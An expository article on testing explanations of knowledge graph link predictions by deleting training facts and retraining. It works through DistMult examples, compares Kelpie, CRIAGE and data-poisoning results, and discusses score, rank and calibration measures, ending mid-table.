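# Using changes in predicted plausibility to evaluate explanations of knowledge graph link predictions

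## Knowledge graphs, predicted links and their explanations

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts about named things, in a form that programs can search and combine. "Knowledge base" usually means the same thing. Each fact is a triple of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Honolulu, located in, USA). The entities, which can be people, cities, proteins or word senses, are the nodes of the graph, and each triple is an arrow from head to tail, labelled with the relation. Wikidata, which volunteers edit alongside Wikipedia, has more than 100 million items. Two older graphs, Freebase and YAGO, supply much of the test data that researchers use.

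These graphs are missing many facts. Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, cite figures from 2014 and 2015 showing that more than 66% of the people in Freebase and DBpedia (a graph built from Wikipedia) had no recorded birthplace. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, cite a 2015 figure showing that 58% of the scientists in DBpedia had no recorded field of expertise. Editors may have filled those gaps since, but the causes remain. According to Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, the sources behind a graph are incomplete, extraction software misses statements, and human editors run out of time.

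A missing triple is therefore little evidence that a fact is false. The running example in that survey is a small graph about Marie Curie that records her Polish citizenship but omits her Russian and French ones. Under the closed-world assumption, any missing triple is false, so Curie was never a French citizen. Most web-scale graphs instead use the open-world assumption, under which a missing triple may be true or false.

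Link prediction infers facts missing from a knowledge graph from the facts already present. For example, Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, note that one may infer (Barack Obama, nationality, USA) from (Barack Obama, born in, Honolulu) and (Honolulu, located in, USA). The conclusion does not follow with certainty. Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, point out that someone born in Athens need not be Greek. A link prediction model therefore takes an incomplete triple such as (Barack Obama, nationality, ?) and ranks every entity in the graph from the best candidate to the worst.

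### How a model scores a triple

Most of the models in this literature are embedding models. They learn a vector, that is, a list of numbers, for each entity and usually for each relation, and a scoring function turns the three vectors of a triple into one number. That number is the plausibility score, and a higher score means that the model favours the triple more. DistMult, from Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, does this with very little machinery:

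$$\phi(h, r, t) = \sum_i h_i \, r_i \, t_i$$

The calculation multiplies the three vectors together coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products.

In an invented example, a DistMult model has to complete (Mara, nationality, ?), where Mara is a politician. The vectors in this example have two coordinates instead of the 100 that Yang and colleagues used. They are (2, 1) for Mara, (1, 2) for the relation "nationality", (3, 1) for Italy and (1, 2) for France.

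- Italy: 2 × 1 × 3 + 1 × 2 × 1 = 8.0
- France: 2 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 × 2 = 6.0

Suppose every other entity scores below 6.0. The model then predicts (Mara, nationality, Italy), with France as the runner-up.

DistMult treats every relation as symmetric, which *Knowledge Base Completion* (2017) calls "clearly unrealistic". Swapping Mara and Italy leaves the products unchanged, so the model also gives 8.0 to the absurd triple (Italy, nationality, Mara). Trouillon and colleagues designed ComplEx to fix this. It keeps DistMult's product but uses complex numbers and takes the conjugate of the tail's vector (flipping the sign of its imaginary part), so the order of head and tail can change the score.

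*Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, by Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, introduced TransE, which adds the relation's vector to the head's vector and rates a triple as more plausible the closer the sum is to the tail's vector. ConvE, by Dettmers and colleagues, reshapes the head and relation vectors into grids, applies convolutional filters to them as an image network would, and compares the result with the tail's vector.

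All of these are fairly old but still in use. Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini note in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2026) that DistMult, ComplEx and their relatives remain particularly popular for very large graphs because they scale well.

Training produces the vectors, starting from random values. For each known triple, it makes false ones by replacing the head or the tail with another entity, then adjusts the vectors so that the known triple scores higher than these corrupted copies. In Yang and colleagues' version, the known triple has to score at least 1 higher to avoid a penalty. If (Mara, born in, Turin) scored 5.0 and the corrupted (Mara, born in, Osaka) scored 4.5, the penalty would be 4.5 − 5.0 + 1 = 0.5, and the next training step would adjust the vectors to reduce it.

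Every training fact that mentions Mara changes Mara's vector in this way. Facts about Turin and Italy change it indirectly, through their effects on other vectors. After training, an embedding model of this kind no longer uses the graph, so a fact can affect the prediction about Mara's nationality only through the changes it made to the vectors during training. Graph neural networks such as NBFNet are an exception because they pass information along the graph's edges when they predict.

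### Ranks, Hits@k and MRR

A plausibility score has no unit. Italy's score of 8.0 does not mean 80%, and 8.0 might be a poor score in another model. Safavi, Koutra and Meij (2020), in *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction*, stress that the usual accuracy measures depend only on the order of the scores, so the scores must be separately corrected, or calibrated, before they can be read as probabilities.

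An entity's rank is one plus the number of candidates with a higher score, so Italy has rank 1 and France rank 2. Researchers nearly always report the filtered rank, which Bordes and colleagues proposed because some questions have several right answers. Suppose a graph already contains Marie Curie's Polish citizenship, and a model is tested on whether it can recover her French citizenship. Ranking Poland first and France second is then not a mistake. The filtered rank therefore leaves out every other answer that the graph already lists as true, which moves France up to rank 1.

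Ranking also needs a rule for ties. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025) counts only the candidates that score strictly higher than the correct answer, while Rossi and colleagues also count those that score the same. If three other candidates tied with the correct answer for the top score, its rank would be 1 under the first rule and 4 under the second.

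Hits@k and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) summarize the ranks over a whole test set. Hits@k is the share of predictions with rank k or better, and the MRR is the average of one divided by the rank. For example, if four predictions have ranks 1, 2, 4 and 20, Hits@1 is 0.25, Hits@10 is 0.75, and the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.45. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and rank changes near the top of the list affect the MRR most.

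The experiments repeatedly use three benchmark graphs. FB15k-237 is a subset of Freebase with 14,541 entities, 237 relations and about 310,000 triples. WN18RR comes from WordNet, a database of word senses, and has more entities (40,943) but only 11 relations and 93,003 triples. YAGO3-10 has 123,182 entities and 37 relations, and mostly describes attributes of people, such as citizenship, gender and profession.

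FB15k-237 and WN18RR are cleaned-up versions of older benchmarks in which many test triples were training triples in reverse. For example, a test triple might link a word to its hyponym (a narrower term) when the training set already contained the matching hypernym link (to the broader term). Dettmers and colleagues showed that a simple rule exploiting such reversals could match the best models of the time. The cleaning also matters for explanations, because on the older graphs the explanation of many predictions would presumably be the same fact in reverse.

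The models still make many errors on the cleaned graphs. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Oracle, will I ever learn?*, trained each of a dozen models 20 times. On FB15k-237, the average MRR was 0.31 for TransE, 0.34 for both DistMult and ConvE, 0.35 for ComplEx and 0.41 for NBFNet. DistMult's forced symmetry evidently does little to lower its score here. For roughly a third of the queries, no run of any model ranked the correct answer first. Many of the predictions that one might want to explain are therefore wrong, and an explanation has to account for why the model made a prediction whether or not it was true.

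### Why explanations point to training facts

The explanations discussed here are local and post-hoc. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as Mara's nationality, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across many predictions. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, used after training to find the reasons for a prediction by a model that was not designed to be readable.

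For images and text, the standard post-hoc methods highlight parts of the input. LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools, assign each input feature a weight for its influence on the output, and a person can interpret the highlighted words or pixels. Rossi and colleagues explain why this fails for link prediction. The scoring function takes three vectors as input, and a person can't interpret their coordinates. In the Mara example, the exact attribution is easy to calculate. The first coordinate contributes 6 of Italy's 8 points and the second contributes 2. But nobody learns anything from this, because the first coordinate doesn't stand for birthplace, profession or anything else with a name.

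Training facts do have a meaning that people can read, so explanations in this field consist of training facts. Lonardi and colleagues define a post-hoc explanation as the training triples that most affect the score of a prediction. Say that the training data contain three facts about Mara:

- f1: (Mara, born in, Turin)
- f2: (Mara, sits in, Italian parliament)
- f3: (Mara, plays, chess)

An explanation of (Mara, nationality, Italy) could then be f1 alone, or f1 and f2 together, or in principle f3.

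Methods differ in which facts they consider. Kelpie, built by Rossi and colleagues, searches for the smallest set of facts that feature the entity, so for Mara it could return f1 but never (Turin, located in, Italy), even if the prediction relied heavily on it. Lonardi and colleagues object to building such limits into the definition of an explanation. They regard the limits as design choices that keep the search manageable, and note that a wider search can sometimes find a shorter explanation that works as well. That seems right, though to keep the Mara example simple, only f1, f2 and f3 can be deleted.

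### Two meanings of "plausibility"

The word "plausibility" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. In work on link prediction, it is what the scoring function estimates. Italy's 8.0 is a plausibility score, computed without human judgment. In work on explanations, it usually means how convincing an explanation looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use it in this second sense and mention that other writers call the same property "persuasiveness". Here, "plausibility" always refers to the model's score, and "persuasiveness" refers to an explanation's appeal to a human reader.

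Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's persuasiveness from its faithfulness, which is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". An explanation can have either property without the other. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use it get better at their task because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached those answers. In a more serious example, a judge reads an explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and believes it shows how the model actually reached its prediction. A persuasive but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case.

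They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality has no place in a test of faithfulness. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also rule out human-provided correct answers as a yardstick, because these bring in ideas about what the model should have done. And they want faithfulness to be a matter of degree, on the grounds that any explanation simplifies and will misfire somewhere. The distinction has lasted: *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) still starts from it. (A different use of the word comes from Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*, who call a model faithful when its scores respect the logic of the knowledge base. That is a property of the model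 and has no bearing on explanations.)

The definition has to be adapted for knowledge graphs. Jacovi and Goldberg were writing about language systems, where the input is a text and the reasoning happens when the model processes it. When DistMult answers the question about Mara, its entire "reasoning process" is four multiplications and an addition. Any influence f1 or f3 had on the answer came during training. A faithful explanation of a link prediction therefore reports which training facts the prediction actually depended on.

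For Mara, nearly anyone would find the birthplace and the seat in parliament a more persuasive explanation than chess. But the model may have learned from a graph in which, by an accident of coverage, most of the chess players are Italian, and then the prediction could depend heavily on f3. Rossi and colleagues make a similar point with Obama. If the explanation of his predicted nationality turned out to be left-handedness, the model would probably be relying on a spurious correlation. That inference holds only if the explanation is faithful. If it isn't, the odd result may come from the explanation method, and a sensible-looking answer such as f1 would be no evidence that the model is sound. Inspecting the three facts can't show which of them the prediction depends on, so the usual test is to delete some of them, retrain the model and see how Italy's score of 8.0 changes.

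## The deletion test: remove the facts, retrain and compare

The retrained model starts from scratch, with the same settings as the original, which gave Italy 8.0 and France 6.0. For Mara, three retrainings might turn out like this (the scores are invented):

- Without f3, the chess fact, Italy scores 7.9 and still ranks first.
- Without f1, the birthplace, Italy scores 7.5 and still ranks first.
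- Without both f1 and f2, the birthplace and the seat in parliament, Italy scores 4.0 and France 5.5. France now ranks first, so the model has lost the prediction.

France's score also fell, although nobody deleted a fact about France, because Mara's vector is used to compute every candidate's score. If retraining moved only that vector, from (2, 1) to (0.5, 1.25), Italy would score 0.5 × 1 × 3 + 1.25 × 2 × 1 = 4.0, and France would score 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 1.25 × 2 × 2 = 5.5. In a real retraining, all the other vectors would shift too.

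By this test, chess is a poor explanation. Deleting it barely lowers Italy's score, so the worry about an accidental link between chess and Italy was groundless. The birthplace alone is a slightly better explanation, and the birthplace and the seat in parliament together pass easily. Deleting both lowers Italy's score by eight times as many points as deleting the birthplace alone, presumably because each fact can partly make up for the loss of the other.

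### Why a score change stands in for faithfulness

Researchers use this test largely because they have no reference list of correct explanations. A benchmark such as FB15k-237 includes withheld facts for checking whether a model's prediction is right, but it doesn't list the reasons why ComplEx ranked a particular entity first. Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Kelpie*, a short software demonstration paper, that embedding models keep no record of each training fact's effect. Retraining without a fact is a way to recover that effect.

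The test also uses no human judges, which meets a requirement set by Jacovi and Goldberg. Whether an explanation passes therefore doesn't depend on how sensible it looks to people. The test works on any model that can be retrained, because it uses only the training data, the training code and the resulting scores. For example, the same experiment works on TransE, ComplEx and ConvE, even though they compute their scores in quite different ways.

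Most importantly, the test makes a vague claim checkable. If the prediction depended on f1 and f2, a model trained without them should favour Italy less, and retraining can show whether it does.

The argument from a falling score to a faithful explanation has four premises:

1. An embedding model's predictions are a product of its training facts, together with its design, its settings and chance.
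2. An explanation of a prediction should report which training facts the prediction depended on.
3. A prediction depended on a set of facts to the extent that the same model, trained without them, would have favoured it less.
4. Deleting the facts and retraining produces that other model.

If all four hold, a larger fall in score or rank means that the explanation has identified more of what the prediction depended on.

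The argument depends most on the claim that an explanation should report how a prediction depends on the training data. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the model's reasoning process. Dependence on training data is a substitute for that process, and different processes can produce the same dependence. The model may have learned that people born in Italian cities tend to be Italian. Or training may simply have placed Mara's vector near those of other people linked to Turin and to parliament, many of whom happen to be Italian. Either process could produce the scores 7.5 and 4.0. Someone who thinks an explanation must distinguish between them should reject the claim, and more careful retraining would not answer the objection.

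Whether the claim holds seems to depend on what the user wants to know. Lonardi and colleagues argue that explanations should answer questions that people actually have about a model. One of their examples is whether a model would rank a chemical reaction (A, produces, B) lower if (A, reacts with, C) had not been in its training data. The deletion test answers that question directly, and for a user who asks it, dependence on training data is the right thing to report. Lonardi and colleagues also warn against treating the answer as a discovery about chemistry or medicine. A fact about two drugs may raise a model's score for a treatment, but only laboratory work can show whether the drugs help patients.

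The premises about retraining raise practical problems rather than disagreements over principle. If f2 can compensate for the loss of f1, deleting f1 alone understates f1's role. Two models trained on identical data can also give different predictions, so some of the observed change may be due to chance.

### Influence and data poisoning

The test came into link prediction in 2019 with Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*. Their method, CRIAGE, looks for the single known fact that most influenced a prediction. They define the influence of a fact $f$ on a target triple as the target's score when the model trains with $f$, minus its score when the model trains without $f$:

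$$\Delta_f(h, r, t) = \phi(h, r, t) - \phi_{-f}(h, r, t)$$

Here $\phi$ is the score from the model trained on the whole graph, and $\phi_{-f}$ is the score from the model trained on the graph without $f$. In the Mara example, f1 has an influence of 8.0 − 7.5 = 0.5 and f3 has an influence of 0.1. A negative value would mean that including the fact lowered the prediction's score.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues credit the idea to earlier work on other tasks, including Koh and Liang's 2017 paper on influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a single training example affects a model. In an example from Pezeshkpour and colleagues, the model predicts that Princess Henriette is a parent of Violante of Bavaria. CRIAGE identifies the known fact that Ferdinand Maria is Violante's father, and removing that fact and retraining the model changes the prediction.

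The CRIAGE paper measures influence by retraining only on two small graphs, Nations with 14 entities and Kinship with 104. For each of 10 random targets, it deletes the neighbouring facts one at a time, retrains after every deletion and records the exact change in the target's score. It uses the results to check the fast estimate that CRIAGE relies on for larger graphs. An exact search would require training a new model for every candidate fact, and each retraining takes time at least proportional to the size of the graph.

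The word "adversarial" in their title comes from the test's other source, research on data poisoning. A poisoning attack alters a model's training data to cause the mistakes the attacker wants. In *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) tried to use such attacks to lower the plausibility scores of chosen facts, noting that graphs such as Freebase accept public contributions. They picked 100 random test facts as targets and allowed four deletions per target on FB15k and one on WN18, the older versions of FB15k-237 and WN18RR. On WN18, the attack lowered TransE's MRR on the targets from 0.39 to 0.11, while random deletions lowered it only to 0.36. On FB15k, the attack lowered it from 0.26 to 0.19, while random deletions left it at 0.26.

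Someone who wants to change a model's prediction looks for the same facts as someone who wants to explain it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) chose which facts to delete by using methods that other researchers had built to explain predictions. They illustrate the danger with a fraud-detection graph in which deleting one fact stops the model from predicting that two people, Sam and Joe, are allies.

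An attack succeeds if removing the facts makes the prediction collapse, whatever the reason. To treat the same result as an explanation, one must also claim that the collapse reveals why the model made the prediction, namely that it depended on those facts. A method can therefore be an excellent attack even when its value as an explanation is debatable.

### Kelpie's protocol and results

Rossi and colleagues turned the deletion test into the benchmark that later work has copied. They define a necessary explanation of a tail prediction as the smallest set of training facts about the head entity whose removal makes the model rank some other tail first. For example, the necessary explanation of (Dante Alighieri, citizenship, Florence) might consist of his birth in Florence and his office as Prior there. For Mara, it would be f1 and f2, unless deleting f2 alone already made the model rank France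 first.

Kelpie estimates the effect of candidate sets by retraining only the head entity's vector. The final evaluation uses full retraining, and Rossi and colleagues ran it as follows:

1. They trained a model and drew 100 random test facts for which it ranked the correct tail first. Hits@1 and MRR over these predictions were therefore both 1.0.
2. They extracted an explanation for each of the 100 predictions.
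3. They deleted the facts in all 100 explanations from the training data together.
4. They retrained the model once on the remaining facts.
5. They ranked the 100 correct tails again and recorded the change in Hits@1 and MRR.

They then repeated the procedure with explanations from other methods. "Kelpie, single fact" is a version of Kelpie that may return only one fact, and "Data Poisoning" is their own implementation of Zhang and colleagues' attack. The results for ComplEx on two of their five datasets were:

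| Source of the explanations | FB15k-237: change in Hits@1 | FB15k-237: change in MRR | YAGO3-10: change in Hits@1 | YAGO3-10: change in MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | −0.59 | −0.413 | −0.96 | −0.858 |
| Kelpie, single fact | −0.44 | −0.244 | −0.87 | −0.718 |
| Data Poisoning | −0.34 | −0.185 | −0.81 | −0.714 |
| CRIAGE | −0.09 | −0.050 | −0.05 | −0.030 |

A change of −0.59 in Hits@1 means that 59 of the 100 predictions lost first place. On YAGO3-10, only four kept first place after the deletion of Kelpie's explanations. Kelpie produced the largest fall in Hits@1 in all 15 combinations of model and dataset that Rossi and colleagues tried.

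The comparison favours Kelpie somewhat, because its explanations could contain up to four facts while the other three methods supplied one each. Zhang and colleagues allowed their own attack four deletions per target on FB15k, so the version in the table is weaker than the original in that respect. Comparing single-fact Kelpie with Data Poisoning is fairer, and the gap in Hits@1 is then 0.10 on FB15k-237 and 0.06 on YAGO3-10.

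Rossi and colleagues note that CRIAGE can consider only facts whose tail is the head or the tail of the prediction. This restriction probably explains much of its poor performance. For (Mara, nationality, Italy), CRIAGE can consider only facts whose tail is Mara or Italy, which excludes f1, f2 and f3. Most facts in YAGO3-10 likewise have the person as the head, so CRIAGE must often have chosen among facts that hardly mattered.

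All four methods damaged predictions less on FB15k-237 than the best ones did on YAGO3-10, and researchers have suggested two reasons. Rossi and colleagues point to bias in FB15k-237, which makes some entities easy to predict regardless of the facts about the head. For instance, if nearly every politician in Mara's graph were Italian, the model might still predict "Italy" after all of Mara's facts were removed. The prediction would then depend on training facts about other politicians, which Kelpie never considers.

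Bhardwaj and colleagues explain a similar gap between FB15k-237 and WN18RR differently. Entities in FB15k-237 have more neighbours, so a prediction probably depends on several facts, and removing one makes less difference. The same reasoning fits YAGO3-10, which has about 9 training facts per entity, compared with about 19 in FB15k-237.

Kelpie's explanations averaged 3.83 facts on FB15k-237, close to the limit of four, compared with 2.27 on YAGO3-10. This suggests that on FB15k-237 its search often failed to find a set of facts that met its threshold. When that happens, Kelpie returns the best set it has seen. Many of these explanations were therefore probably not necessary explanations in the defined sense, which fits with 41 predictions surviving.

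A later replication found much smaller effects than these 2022 results. Lonardi and colleagues (2025) applied the same protocol to 50 top-ranked predictions by ComplEx on FB15k-237. After the deletions and one retraining, Hits@1 was 72% for Kelpie's explanations, 78% for single-fact Kelpie, 80% for Data Poisoning and 96% for CRIAGE. Deleting the facts in Kelpie's explanations overturned 14 of the 50 predictions, so Hits@1 fell by 0.28, compared with the 0.59 that Rossi and colleagues found.

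The order of the methods is unchanged, although the gap between single-fact Kelpie and Data Poisoning is due to a single prediction. The falls, however, are smaller. Lonardi and colleagues had chosen new training settings, because under the original ones the model's loss on validation data rose during training. They also deleted 50 explanations at once instead of 100. Their experiment does not separate the effects of these differences, but it does show that −0.59 is not a fixed property of Kelpie's explanations. When they plotted the rank of each prediction separately, many of the 50 had not moved under any method, which an average fall in MRR does not reveal.

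### What joint deletion does to a single explanation

Rossi and colleagues deleted all the explanations together to save time. Their table of necessary explanations covers 55 combinations of model, dataset and method, which required 55 retrainings instead of the 5,500 needed to test each explanation separately. Zhang and colleagues had also made all their changes to the data at once, and Lonardi and colleagues followed Kelpie's approach.

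However, the test no longer evaluates each explanation separately. When Mara's prediction fails after a joint deletion, the cause may be the removal of facts in Mara's explanation, in another prediction's explanation, or in both together.

Suppose a method explains (Mara, nationality, Italy) with f1 alone. This explanation fails when tested separately, because Italy's score drops only to 7.5 and Italy stays first. Now suppose the same batch includes the prediction (Italian parliament, located in, Rome). The candidate facts for explaining this prediction are those that mention the Italian parliament, including f2, (Mara, sits in, Italian parliament). If the method selects f2, the joint deletion removes both f1 and f2. Italy's score then falls to 4.0, France ranks first with 5.5, and the evaluation counts f1 as a successful explanation of Mara's nationality.

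Interference can also make a good explanation look bad. Suppose the method correctly explains Mara's nationality with f1 and f2, but other explanations in the batch contain facts that support France. If deleting those facts lowered France's score to 3.5, Italy would stay first with 4.0. The evaluation would then record a failure, even though deleting only f1 and f2 would have overturned the prediction.

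It is hard to say how often this happens. If the explanations did not overlap, Kelpie's 100 explanations for ComplEx removed about 383 of the 272,115 training facts in FB15k-237, or 0.14%, and about 227 of more than a million in YAGO3-10. So few deletions would rarely interfere with one another if they were scattered at random, but explanations consist of facts close to the predictions in the batch, and well-connected entities are likely to appear in several of them. Kelpie also removes up to four times as many facts as the single-fact methods, so interference could affect its results more.

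Deleting up to 100 of CRIAGE's facts at once and retraining the same models once lowered Hits@1 by only 0.09 on FB15k-237 and 0.05 on YAGO3-10. Retraining and joint deletion by themselves therefore probably did not cause most of Kelpie's falls of 0.59 and 0.96. This comparison is weaker than a proper control because CRIAGE's facts may lie in parts of the graph where collisions are less likely.

The background level can be far higher in other experiments. Bhardwaj and colleagues took 100 predictions that ComplEx ranked first on FB15k-237 and deleted one fact for each. Hits@1 fell from 1.00 to 0.51 when the facts were chosen at random from the whole graph, and to between 0.39 and 0.40 when their best methods chose them. Most of the drop therefore also occurred with random deletions. One hundred facts are only 0.04% of the training data, so the drop after random deletions is more likely to come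 from chance differences between training runs than from the deletions themselves. On WN18RR, Hits@1 for ComplEx fell only to 0.93 after random deletions across the graph, compared with 0.19 after the best-chosen ones.

Rossi and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on 10 different samples of 100 predictions and got similar values. This is good evidence that the averages don't depend on the particular sample. It provides little evidence about interference, because each repetition again deleted a whole batch of explanations together.

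The averages are therefore more trustworthy than the individual verdicts behind them. If one method's explanations overturn 96 predictions and another's overturn 5, interference is unlikely to account for the gap. A user who wants to know whether f1 and f2 explain Mara's nationality needs to retrain the model with only f1 and f2 removed. Researchers comparing methods could do the same for 10 of their 100 predictions, chosen at random. This would add 10 retrainings per method and show how often the separate verdicts match the joint ones.

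## Measuring the change: scores, ranks and explanation length

Retraining produces new scores. There are several ways to use them to measure how much worse the prediction has become, and these can give different results for the same deletion. In the Mara example, removing the birthplace (f1) lowers Italy's score from 8.0 to 7.5. Suppose it also lowers France's score from 6.0 to 5.5. The table compares this with removing both f1 and f2 (the seat in parliament). To keep the arithmetic short, Italy and France are the only candidates.

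| | Original model | Without f1 | Without f1 and f2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's score | 8.0 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| France's score | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Italy's margin over France | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| Italy's probability (logistic) | 0.9997 | 0.9994 | 0.98 |
| Italy's probability (softmax) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Italy's rank | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Mara's birthplace, f1, raised Italy's score a little but didn't change the margin or the rank. It raised France's score by the same amount, perhaps because being born in Turin marks Mara as European. So f1 helps explain Italy's score, but not why the model chose Italy over France.

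The margin seems the most useful of these numbers for a single prediction. It doesn't change when both countries are affected equally, and it would shrink if the lead narrowed, even if the rank stayed at 1. But it depends on a single rival, so if a deletion lifted Spain above France, the margins before and after would refer to different countries.

The two probability rows use common conversions. The logistic function converts each score $s$ separately into $1/(1+e^{-s})$, while softmax divides $e^s$ by the sum of $e^s$ over all candidates. When Italy loses first place, its probability falls by less than 2 percentage points under the logistic function and by 70 under softmax. Readers therefore need to know which conversion was used to interpret a reported "drop in probability". *How to Turn Your Knowledge Graph Embeddings into Generative Models* (2023) notes that the logistic function can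 mislead when a model's scores are not centred on zero. Mara's scores are not centred on zero, so all the logistic values are close to 1.

### Why raw scores are hard to compare

A DistMult score is a product of three vectors, so if retraining made every vector 10% longer, every score would grow by a third (1.1³ = 1.331). Italy's score would rise from 8.0 to 10.6 and France's from 6.0 to 8.0. The margin would grow from 2.0 to 2.7, but the ranking would stay the same. Training does little to prevent this. In the version by Yang and colleagues, the penalty disappears once a known triple scores 1 higher than its corrupted copy, and many different sets of scores meet that condition. A fall of 0.5 after a deletion may therefore be partly a change of scale.

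Score changes are even harder to compare between models. Safavi and colleagues tested how well models predict the relation between two given entities, using a version of Freebase. TransE ranked the right relation first 85% of the time and ComplEx 88%. But after softmax, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.80 for TransE and 0.06 for ComplEx, because TransE gave nearly every candidate the same score. The same 0.5 drop in score could therefore be large for one model and trivial for the other. The survey *A Birds Eye View on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2022) describes a triple's score as showing only its relative order within a single prediction.

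Dividing by the original score helps to some extent, because the result has no unit. *eXpath* (Sun, Shi and Tong, 2024) measures the relevance of a group of facts as one minus the ratio of the new score to the old one. For f1 this gives 1 − 7.5/8.0 ≈ 0.06. A change of scale between two full trainings would still distort the result. The formula also requires positive scores. TransE scores are usually negative distances, and if one worsened from −2 to −3, the formula would give 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which looks like an improvement.

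### What calibration can and cannot repair

Calibration fits a function from scores to probabilities, using held-out triples, so that about 70% of the predictions with a probability of 0.7 turn out to be true. Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, in the formula

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down as the score rises. Both leave the model's vectors as they are.

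The improvement can be large. Tabacof and Costabello (2019), in *Probability Calibration for Knowledge Graph Embedding Models*, measured it with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the truth (1 or 0). Half of their test triples were true, so giving every triple a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25. On FB13, a set of facts about famous people, ComplEx with the plain logistic function scored much worse, at 0.481, and Platt scaling brought it down to 0.177. On WN11, which comes from WordNet, Platt scaling only brought ComplEx from 0.490 to 0.240, because calibration can't add information that the model lacks.

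Calibration could remove changes of scale from the deletion test, but only if researchers refit it after every retraining. If all scores grew by a third, a smaller value of $a$ would compensate, but keeping the old values of $a$ and $b$ would carry the change into the probabilities. Isotonic regression would also hide the effect of deleting f1 if the scores 8.0 and 7.5 fell on the same step of the staircase.

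The size of a calibrated drop also depends on an assumption about how many of the triples in question are true. Knowledge graphs rarely record false facts, so Tabacof and Costabello generate false triples by corruption and weight them to match a base rate the user must supply. Suppose that, with a base rate of one half, the fit for Mara's graph is $a = 1$ and $b = -6$ (invented values) both before and after the deletion of f1. Italy's probability then falls from 0.88 to 0.82. With a base rate of one in ten, the same scores would give a fall from about 0.45 to 0.33. Although neither model has changed, the drop nearly doubles, from 6 points to 12.

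Calibration is also unreliable for new facts, which are the predictions people most want explained. When Safavi and colleagues counted every missing triple as false, standard methods reduced the average error to one or two percentage points. They then had crowd workers check predictions that were absent from the graph and had a confidence of at least 80%. Only 55% of the calibrated ones were true. A likely reason is that the calibration had treated missing facts as false. The error also varied by relation, from below 4% for the countries where a language is spoken to above 10% for the location that contains a place, although the second relation is 15 times more common in the graph. A 10-point drop for one relation may therefore not be equivalent to a 10-point drop for another.

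Later work has tried to improve on this. *BLADE* (2026) compares calibrators fitted to the whole graph with calibrators fitted to each relation, and tests them on harder false triples whose entities are of the right type. *How to Turn Your Knowledge Graph Embeddings into Generative Models* rebuilds models such as ComplEx so that their outputs form a probability distribution over triples, and these versions were better calibrated than the originals in 19 of 24 cases. Their probabilities might be a more natural unit for the deletion test. Still, the deletion test examines what the model's preference depended on, which calibration does not measure. Calibration concerns how often predictions are true, and a model can depend heavily on f1 for a false prediction.

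### What ranks hide

A rank stays the same when all scores stretch or shift together, which is a good reason for its popularity in deletion tests, but it discards the distances between scores. In an illustration from Safavi and colleagues, a model gives a score of 0.91 to (Beyoncé, citizen, India), 0.04 to the USA and 0.02 to jazz music. If a deletion cut India's score to 0.05, the USA would still have rank 2, although its gap to first place would have shrunk from 0.87 to 0.01. Conversely, when hundreds of candidates have nearly equal scores, a tiny fall in a prediction's score can lower its rank by hundreds of places.

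This is also why Hits@k and MRR didn't show the rising validation loss that led Lonardi and colleagues to replace Kelpie's training settings. They explain that ranks reduce score differences to whole steps, whereas the loss depends on the size of those differences. Their new settings fixed the problem but lowered the MRR on test data from 0.365 to 0.311. They add that the problem doesn't undermine Kelpie's published results, which rely on ranks, but it would matter to anyone who used that model's scores.

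Averaging ranks over many predictions introduces another choice. Lonardi and colleagues illustrate it with two predictions that both start at rank 2, so their MRR is 0.5. Three explanation methods each propose facts to delete, and retraining gives the following results:

| Method | New ranks | Mean rank change | MRR | Hits@1 | Hits@2 | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 8 | 3 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
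| B | 3 and 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 and 4 | 1 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

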